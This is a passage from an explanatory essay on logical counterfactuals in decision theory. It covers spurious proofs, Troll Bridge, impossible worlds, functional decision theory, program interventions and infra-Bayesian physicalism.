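More computation makes the answers worse in another way. An inductor that has run long enough to compute A's output gives every other output a probability near zero, and the probabilities it conditions on those outputs become unreliable. It may also compute a predictor's prediction and treat it as fixed, as in the "Agent simulates predictor" puzzle.

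*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* suggests that the agent use beliefs from an earlier day, when it did not yet know its choice, and decide on that day whether to explore. The predictor is strong enough to follow this earlier reasoning, so it can foresee the exploration. An agent that takes one box to explore therefore finds the closed box full and learns to take one box.

Early beliefs don't include what the agent has learned since. Suppose it also receives 3,000,000 dollars for taking both boxes, but only if a certain hard-to-compute bit is 1. It should take both boxes exactly when the bit is 1. If its early beliefs include this behavior, then under those beliefs taking both boxes is strong evidence that the bit is 1 and has an expected value of about 3,001,000 dollars. Taking both therefore looks best even after the agent has computed that the bit is 0. The agent would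 take both boxes every time, contrary to its early beliefs.

The agent needs to combine its early ignorance of its own action with its later knowledge of the bit. If the action and the bit are independent, it can add the bit to its early beliefs and compare actions. If they are related, adding the bit also reveals information about the action. The proposal borrows from differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that published results reveal little about any one person. The agent constructs a noisy variable that carries as much information as possible about the useful facts and none about its action, then conditions its early beliefs on that variable.

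The post sketched a proof that an agent of this kind does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, up to a small margin. Its author later added a warning about "major flaws". The theorem and examples work only with a different measure of information from the one in the post. The agent's designer also has to choose the useful facts carefully, not just include plenty of them, so the approach relies heavily on the designer already knowing which facts should stay fixed.

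### Computations that the agent has already done

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. An agent knows the value of a bit b. A much more powerful predictor knows everything relevant except b, which it considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent again takes a five or a ten. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take the five if b were 0.

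The best policy is to take the five when b is 0 and the ten when b is 1, which pays 5 or 110, an average of 57.50. An agent that uses its current knowledge takes the ten in both cases and averages 10. It does so when b is 1 because its present choice has no bearing on what it would do if b were 0, and when b is 0 because the extra 100 is not available. Poker players face the same problem, as do people who refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have something to hide.

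UDT solves the ordinary version by choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned b. An agent that learns b by thinking would have to use the beliefs it had before that thinking. An inductor's early prices are a poor substitute for prior probabilities, because traders have not yet had time to correct them. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to get around this, but reports that the resulting agent sets aside which logical theory it is in rather than the results of computations.

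Demski and colleagues illustrate what a solution should do with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. On heads, Omega asks you for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives you 100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts only what you would do after the tosses you saw, you should use them and pay when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw. An agent that is uncertain about computations should likewise use its later, better beliefs, unless something in the situation depends on what it would have done without those beliefs.

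To state this, they divide the expected utility of a supposition s about the agent's action into branches, one for each possible observation o:

E(u | s) = Σ P(o | s) × E(u | s, o)

If supposing s makes almost no difference to the probabilities of the branches, or to the expected utility of any branch except one, the agent can choose as if it had updated on being in that branch. This applies the counterfactual test to branches of possibility instead of world programs, and the agent can again ignore what the supposition does not change.

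It is not obvious what counts as an observation for computations. Demski and colleagues use the agent's complete list of prices. However, an inductor prices only finitely many sentences on a given day, and a sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any of them, so it has no price. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished construction called Bayesian Logical Induction that assigns probabilities to these long sentences. In it, the probability of a sentence, given that tomorrow's price list is Q, must equal the sentence's price in Q. Today's price must also be the average of tomorrow's possible prices. If a sentence costs 60 cents today, for example, tomorrow's price may be 90 or 30 cents with equal probability. Under these two conditions, a change in price works like an ordinary update on evidence.

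The rules also allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which makes any actual change a probability-zero event. The agent would also need sensible conditionals of the form "if my price list were Q, I would return a". Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further coherence rules would provide them. They report that logical induction as it stands does not support a suitable version of UDT, and that an earlier attempt with Martín Soto produced a version, but "not a very good one".

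### Troll Bridge

An agent can have good data about an action and still reject it because of a proof. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem that he credits mostly to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the purely logical version, the reason counts as dumb if PA, the agent's proof system, is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge explodes, and 0 for not crossing. Apart from these payoffs, this is the world program from Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about short proofs.

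Demski's agent takes the action with the highest provable utility, but the simpler agent from that counterexample is enough to show his argument, which uses Löb's theorem. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, world() returns −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.
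3. PA can follow the agent's run, so it also proves that the agent crosses. With X, it then proves that world() returns both 10 and −10.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and world() returns −10.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent doesn't cross, although PA is consistent and the bridge would have held.

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. He doesn't blame it for staying put, since it can't prove that its own logic is safe. The agent's reasoning implies that crossing would make PA inconsistent, which leads to a false positive in the counterfactual test. For example, a program might search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 without ever mentioning the agent. PA proves that this search succeeds if the agent crosses, but doesn't prove that it succeeds if the agent stays.

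A commenter thought it was sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski compared this to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. Another commenter pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to suit a different agent.

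One would expect probabilities to help, because an agent could weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a gain of 10. In the probabilistic version, the agent crosses at once if it gives crossing probability 0, stays at once if it gives staying probability 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The argument becomes:

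1. Suppose that X has a proof, so that the agent's expected utility for crossing is −10 whenever crossing has positive probability.
2. Staying yields 0, so the agent never crosses by comparing utilities.
3. If it crosses at all, it does so because it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof.

The agent now makes the plain mistake of staying even if an explosion would lose it only a millionth of a unit, because it considers the explosion certain.

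This argument requires an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it sees proved, can reason about its own code, and has some rule that makes it take actions for reasons other than their expected utility. The agent does not need to know all of mathematics, as long as it eventually finds this proof. The rule for actions of probability 0 is a version of the chicken rule, and random exploration can replace it if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings.

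Demski claims, without proof, that the argument extends to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each round, then find the proof and stop crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls this argument "rather sketchy" and reports that further discussion suggested the bridge might be passable. Its version of the problem assigns 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to an explosion and 0.5 to staying.

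The answer depends on how quickly prices respond to proofs. If prices can lag, a wealthy trader that expects a safe crossing can keep the price of X down even after someone proves it, and step 1 fails. But a proved sentence that costs less than a dollar offers a sure profit, so the usual reasons for wanting good probabilities are also reasons to remove the lag. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, cannot find the proof, so it can pass if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good. However, it also cannot recognise a scrambled copy of itself by reasoning about code.

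Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard case against evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, and the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of bad logic. Both reason as if they had observed the action, and infer from it what the world is like. Dropping the chicken rule would block the argument at the bridge, but it would also allow the far more common spurious proofs again. Demski thought the solution might be a full account of logical counterfactuals, or that agents might have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

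## Other ways to make sense of the impossible supposition

Proof search and logical inductors both draw conclusions from the supposition "agent() returns 2", but neither determines which other facts should change with it. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways to determine this. We can compare them by asking whether they identify which parts of a world program would change, or whether someone has to specify those parts in advance.

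Nesov's world2() is a useful test case because its predictor runs agent2(), a different program that always returns the same output as agent(). Suppose again that agent() in fact returns 1. A good account should imply that if agent() returned 2, agent2() would too, the closed box would be empty, and world2() would return 1,000.

### Closest worlds

The standard philosophical theory of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. To evaluate "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", we consider the possible worlds in which I strike it and pick those most similar to the actual world. The counterfactual is true if the match lights in all of these most similar worlds. If the supposition holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is trivially true, because there is no world where the supposition holds and the conclusion fails.

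A fixed program returns the same output in every possible world. So if agent() returns 1, the statement "if agent() returned 2, world2() would return u" is true for every number u, which makes the counterfactual test useless. Comparing outputs 1 and 2 gives a positive result even for a world that always returns 5, because output 2 would have every consequence. Comparing outputs 2 and 3 gives a negative result even for a world that calls the agent directly, because both outputs would have the same consequences.

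People don't usually reason this way about impossible suppositions. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, it seems true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. They think this would still seem right after a proof that P is not equal to NP.

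Nolan, Francesco Berto and others account for such judgments by adding impossible worlds, in which contradictions can be true and the laws of logic can fail. For world2(), these include:

- A world where agent() and agent2() both return 2, the box is empty, and world2() returns 1,000.
- A world where agent() returns 2 but agent2() returns 1, the box is full, and world2() returns 1,001,000.
- A world where agent() returns 2 and world2() returns 5 for no reason.

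The test now depends on which of these worlds is closest to the actual one. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer than any impossible world, but this doesn't help us choose between impossible worlds. Counting the facts that change doesn't help much either. In the world that pays 1,000, four facts change: both outputs, the contents of the box and the payment. In the world that pays 1,001,000, only agent()'s output and the payment change, so it seems closer, and on that ranking the agent takes both boxes. But this world also breaks the equality between agent() and agent2(), and if that equality matters enough, the world that pays 1,000 is closer. Drescher's objection already raised this choice, and it has to be settled before a theory of impossible worlds can rank the two.

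### Williamson's defence of triviality

Timothy Williamson defends the view that all counterpossibles are true. He explains the intuition that some are false by a rule of thumb we use, which is to reject "if p were true, q would be false" once we accept "if p were true, q would be true". The rule works for possible suppositions, but we also apply it to impossible ones.

Mathematicians break this rule in ordinary proofs. If there were a largest prime number p, then (1 × 2 × 3 × … × p) + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it and there would be no other primes. It would also be composite, because it is greater than p. The proof that there is no largest prime requires both conclusions.

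In another of Williamson's examples, someone answered 11 when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that this person would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1.

Williamson also appeals to the rule that we can replace a name with another name for the same thing. If agent() returns 1, "agent()" and "1" refer to the same number, so the supposition "agent() is 2" becomes "1 is 2", from which we can infer nothing about boxes. Defenders of impossible worlds reject such replacements in counterpossibles. They point out that we already reject these replacements in reports of belief, since a person can believe that agent() is 2 without believing that 1 is 2.

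Even if Williamson is right about the meaning of counterfactuals, an agent still needs a relation that connects output 2 with a payment of 1,000 but not with a payment of 5. On his view, that relation can't be the truth of a counterfactual.

### A graph of subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory puts the missing information in a graph. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) starts with two calculators that both compute 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, even if they have different designs and are on opposite sides of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in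 Paris were green.

The method adapts Judea Pearl's theory of causal intervention. A causal graph has variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. To intervene on a variable, one sets its value, ignores the arrows that lead into it, and recalculates everything that its outgoing arrows lead to. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the physical act. A functional decision theorist intervenes on a variable F for the output of the agent's decision function and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility V:

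E(V | do(F = a))

In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from F to both the choice and the prediction, and from the prediction to the closed box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting F to "one box" gives a 99% chance that the closed box is full, so the expected payment is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Setting F to "both boxes" gives an expected payment of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

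The graph can also remove the false positive in the example where a digit of pi decides the agent's choice. The arrow runs from the digit to the agent's output, so intervening on the output doesn't change the digit, and the test is negative. The same applies when two programs are correlated only because both usually match a third. But the statement "agent() returns 1 exactly when the digit is odd" doesn't specify the arrow's direction, so someone has to supply it.

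Someone also has to draw the arrow to agent2(), whose code may look nothing like the agent's. Even finding every perfect copy would not be enough. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. With an arrow from the agent's function to the opponent's move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Without the arrow, the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent therefore cooperates only if the graph includes the arrow.

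Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operation that could suppose any logical statement true and adjust all the other probabilities. They did not know how to define one, so their theory takes the graph as an input. They call finding such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the theory. Pearl showed how to learn causal arrows from observations and experiments, but nobody can run an experiment in which 6288 + 1048 equals anything other than 7336.

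Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that people can reason well before they know which statement is contradictory, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can do so after it has worked out its own output.

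### Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

We can avoid an impossible supposition by changing the program instead of supposing that the same program returns something else. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines such a change exactly. An intervention sets some of a program's variables at the start and then blocks every instruction that would alter them, while the rest of the program runs as usual. The result is a different program, whose output is an ordinary fact.

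In one of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam each want to help their neighbour Alf unless the other is already helping. If Alf is in trouble, each checks whether the other is on the way, forms an intention, and later acts on it without checking again. Setting "Alf is in trouble" to true makes both of them go, because each checks before the other has left. Setting "Bea is going" to true from the start as well makes Cam stay at home. Theories based on similar worlds don't allow both results. In those theories, if Alf's trouble would make both of them go, adding that Bea goes can't keep Cam away. Icard's results depend on the steps of the computation as well as its final values.

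Icard also defines when one variable directly influences another. X is a direct cause of Y if, with every variable other than Y held fixed, changing only the value of X can change Y. This is close to a counterfactual test for variables. A search through all possible pairs of runs that differ only in X will eventually find any influence that exists, but if there is none, the search may never end. Icard proves that no program can decide the question in every case, because such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program computes a constant function, which is impossible.

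The definition leaves open which variables to hold fixed. In the original Newcomb program, agent() returns 1 and the program stores the result in two variables, "prediction" and "choice". Holding only "choice" at 2 gives 1,001,000, because the prediction is still 1. Holding both at 2 gives 1,000. If the programmer had called agent() once and used the stored result twice, holding that single variable at 2 would also give 1,000. Both programs return 1,000,000 when no variable is held fixed, so the counterfactual result depends on how the program is written and which variables are chosen.

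Icard wanted to explain what conditionals mean in ordinary language, and his method treats causal and other dependence alike. It handles "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". It can therefore follow a logical connection that the program computes, such as a prediction obtained by calling agent(), but not the connection between agent() and agent2() if the two pieces of code merely happen to return the same output.

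### A variant of the agent

A related proposal, posted on an online forum, replaces the agent with a variant that takes a given action in one situation and otherwise behaves as before. The world program takes the agent as a parameter. For the five-and-ten problem, a simplified version is:

```
def variant(agent, situation, choice):
    def new_agent(s):
        return choice if s == situation else agent(s)
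    return new_agent

def world(some_agent):
    return 10 if some_agent("two bills") == 10 else 5
```

The agent looks for proofs about what world() returns for the variant that takes the five and for the one that takes the ten. It returns 5 and 10 respectively, whatever the original agent does. A sound proof system can't prove that the variant that takes the ten gets 0, because that is false. The agent's decision can't make it true either, so the Löbian argument that led the agent to take five dollars no longer works.

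A commenter replied that this was basically a causal intervention and might fail on problems that proof-based UDT was designed to solve. In Newcomb's problem, if the world program uses its parameter for both the prediction and the choice, the variants correctly get 1,000,000 and 1,000. But if it predicts with agent2(), changing the parameter doesn't change the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, just like the agent that replaced only the call to agent() in world2(). As the equivalence between substitution and implication showed, the method works only after someone has rewritten the world so that every relevant copy is explicit.

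The proposal has a similar drawback, which its author accepted, in games between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. When the agent considers cooperating, it imagines the opponent facing a variant of the agent that cooperates unconditionally, and the opponent defects against that variant. The agent concludes that the opponent will defect whatever the agent does, so it defects too.

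Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking "What if I used a different decision function?" instead of "What if my function returned a different output?" Suppose the agent's actual function is d and it considers using f. To get Newcomb's problem right, it has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f. It therefore still needs to know what would follow if d behaved differently than it does, which is the original problem.

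### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor argued in 2020 that decision theorists could do without logical counterfactuals. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X while believing it could have taken Y. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A outputs X. To maintain that it could have taken Y, it seems to need a world in which A outputs Y, which is logically incoherent. Taylor offered two ways to avoid this problem.

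According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. Before acting, the robot can still compare its options as a proof-searching agent does, by working out which results are certain to follow from each.

Taylor saw that relying on material implications makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because they are useless to an observer that already knows what the other will do. Spurious counterfactuals also remain a problem. Abram Demski suggested that a nonrealist should use conditional beliefs instead. He claimed that an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge if it treated conditional probabilities as basic, rather than calculating each one as a ratio of two other probabilities.

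Taylor's other alternative, which she preferred, is that acting differently would mean having had different source code, because the same code can't produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different and it would have found that its code was B, not A. The programmers would have written B, so something earlier in the history of the world would have been different too, but the resulting world contains no contradiction.

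It also blocks the usual spurious proof. The robot may prove that code A outputs X, but it can't infer that taking Y would lead to disaster, because it believes that if it took Y, its code would not be A. Taylor concluded that the robot doesn't need the chicken rule. She was less sure about Troll Bridge, because a troll could punish some ways of altering the code, such as inserting a special case.

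Demski's main objection was that the most plausible world in which the agent has different code may be very unlike ours. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left has always given a reward of 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine an agent that would go right after this experience. Perhaps such agents mostly exist in worlds where this sequence of choices is very unusual and going right gives a reward of 100. The agent might then go right, although nothing it has seen suggests that right gives a higher reward.

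Demski made this more precise with a series of imaginary agents that have exceptions in their code. The Nth agent goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose a tenth of these agents live in worlds with much higher rewards than the real one. By about N = 10, the real agent will probably find one whose world looks very attractive. Whenever the real agent has gone right less than about a tenth of the time, it has an incentive to imitate that agent, so it never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted that he was reasoning loosely about a theory that had no decision procedure yet.

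Taylor replied that supposing the same code to return a different output is even stranger. If a program that maximises some quantity goes right when left is plainly better, it is easier to believe that the program is maximising something else, or isn't a maximiser, than that going right maximises that quantity. She agreed that the problem resembled the smoking lesion, because her approach also treats an action as evidence about what kind of agent one is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail for the reason he had given.

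Taylor also agreed with another commenter that the theory doesn't determine which code B to imagine. This matters in world2(), where the result depends on how agent2() came to match the agent. If someone made agent2() by scrambling the agent's code, they would presumably have scrambled B instead, and the prediction changes. If another programmer wrote agent2() independently, it is less clear why different code in the agent should affect agent2(). The proposal removes the logical contradiction, but it requires a theory of how both programs came to exist.

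### Which computations a universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an ambitious attempt to find computations in a physical description. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021, according to AXRP's *14* (2022), a podcast interview with Kosoy. They wanted a theory that didn't need bridge hypotheses. If an agent describes the world through its own camera, it can add the rule that the laws of physics change when every pixel turns black, because that rule is simple to state in terms of pixels. Putting a towel over the camera would then leave the agent uncertain about physics. In a physical description, the same rule is very complicated, because a camera is a complicated object.

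The theory starts with a finite collection of programs. Kosoy and Appel call any list that gives an output for each program a computational universe. Most of these lists contain errors, such as 7 × 9 = 42, so they resemble impossible worlds. A hypothesis combines beliefs about the lists with beliefs about physical states. For world2(), a hypothesis might allow only lists in which agent() and agent2() have the same output, and only physical states in which the box is full exactly when that output is 1.

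The bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world runs. It considers sets of lists that are indistinguishable given a physical history. If every list in the set gives 63 for 7 × 9, then the universe has computed 7 × 9. If one list gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer. As *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains, nobody in such a universe has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

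### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

If a universe does not run a program, the program's output could be different while everything physical stayed the same. For example, if the only physical object is a lamp, the output could be 1 instead of 0 without any change to the lamp. The bridge transform checks whether the hypothesis permits such changes.

1. The lamp is always off, and the agent has no fixed probability for the program's output. Its hypothesis allows every probability from 0 to 1.
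2. To check whether the program might not be running, we change its output to 0 in every case and leave the lamp off. The hypothesis allows this. It also allows us to change the output to 1 in every case, so the program need not be running.
3. Now suppose the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. If the lamp is off and we change the output from 0 to 1, the result contradicts the hypothesis. The universe must therefore be running the program.
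4. Return to the lamp that is always off, but give the agent a single probability distribution in which each output has probability 1/2. If we change the output to 0 in every case, the probability of 0 becomes 1. The hypothesis requires it to be 1/2, so it forbids the change.
5. The transform now concludes that the program is running, although nothing in the universe depends on it.

With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program therefore counts as running in every universe. Kosoy and Appel need Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism represents it roughly as a set of probability distributions the agent considers possible. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected loss across that set is smallest.

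Some cases fall between the two lamps. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. If the agent has no fixed probability for the output, it can give "the program is not running" a probability of at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4.

### Choosing a policy in this theory

The agent's own code is one of the programs. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps the possibilities in which its code follows that policy and finds the worst expected loss among them. In world2(), supposing that agent() returns 2 leaves only lists in which agent2() also returns 2, so the box is empty. This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, just as a proof-searching agent must not be able to prove what it will do.

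Kosoy and Appel restrict the supposition more than UDT does. They apply the supposed policy only to real histories. A history is real if the universe has run the agent's code at each earlier step and the code gave the actions that the history records. The restriction is needed because someone might run the agent's code with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for its actions in such a run could never trust its memory enough to learn.

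The theory comes closer than the others to finding the parts that would change. The transform finds the copies in a physical description from how physical states vary with the outputs of programs, so nobody has to mark them. But the hypothesis must already connect those outputs with the physical states, and agent() with agent2(). Kosoy and Appel intend the agent to learn these connections by weighing many hypotheses, favoring simpler ones, though they had not proved that it would.

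This theory also does not distinguish between logically equivalent programs, so a universe that runs merge sort counts as running insertion sort on the same list. The digit of pi is again a problem, because if the hypothesis includes the fact that agent() returns 1 exactly when the digit is odd, a universe that prints the digit also fixes the agent's output and so seems to count as running the agent.

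The result also depends on what the agent already knows. If a hypothesis includes the fact that agent() returns 1, then agent() returns 1 in every list the hypothesis allows, so agent() counts as running whatever the physical state is. Kosoy and Appel considered whether this makes the running of a program subjective. They suggested that it may not, because the agent is part of the universe, so the universe contains a record of any fact the agent has learned. They left a formal treatment for later work.

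### The monotonicity principle

The original bridge transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the physics might always reveal a computation that a coarser one missed. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, this restricts what it can want. Suppose it wants to prevent a universe from running a simulation of someone in pain. Whatever policy it follows, it can't rule out that the simulation is running, so the worst case always includes it and the wish has no effect on the agent's choices.

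Kosoy and Appel call the resulting restriction the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations can never make things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be at least as bad as having one, and having one at least as bad as having both, so the agent can't regard the red room as worse than nothing. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst outcome and can never regard extra copies of itself as bad. Other agents must regard the destruction of everything they care about as the worst outcome.

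Many people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so this is a serious objection to the theory as an account of human preferences. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered the possibilities that the formalism is wrong, that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and that people should accept the principle. They argued that an AI that followed it might still do what people want in most cases. Exceptions would include a choice between the destruction of everything and an even worse future.

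*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by using a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly, this version assumes that a program is not running unless the hypothesis requires it to be. It keeps the possibilities in which as few computational facts as possible have left a trace in the physical world, then adds whatever is needed for consistency. The agent can now prefer that a program not run and act on that preference. The hypothesis still can't include knowledge that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe has computed it.

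Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in their original work and expected it to make learning harder. Suppose a coarse description of a machine shows no trace of a program, so the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. A closer look at the circuits may then show that it is. According to an early outline of the revision, an agent can still learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that it isn't.
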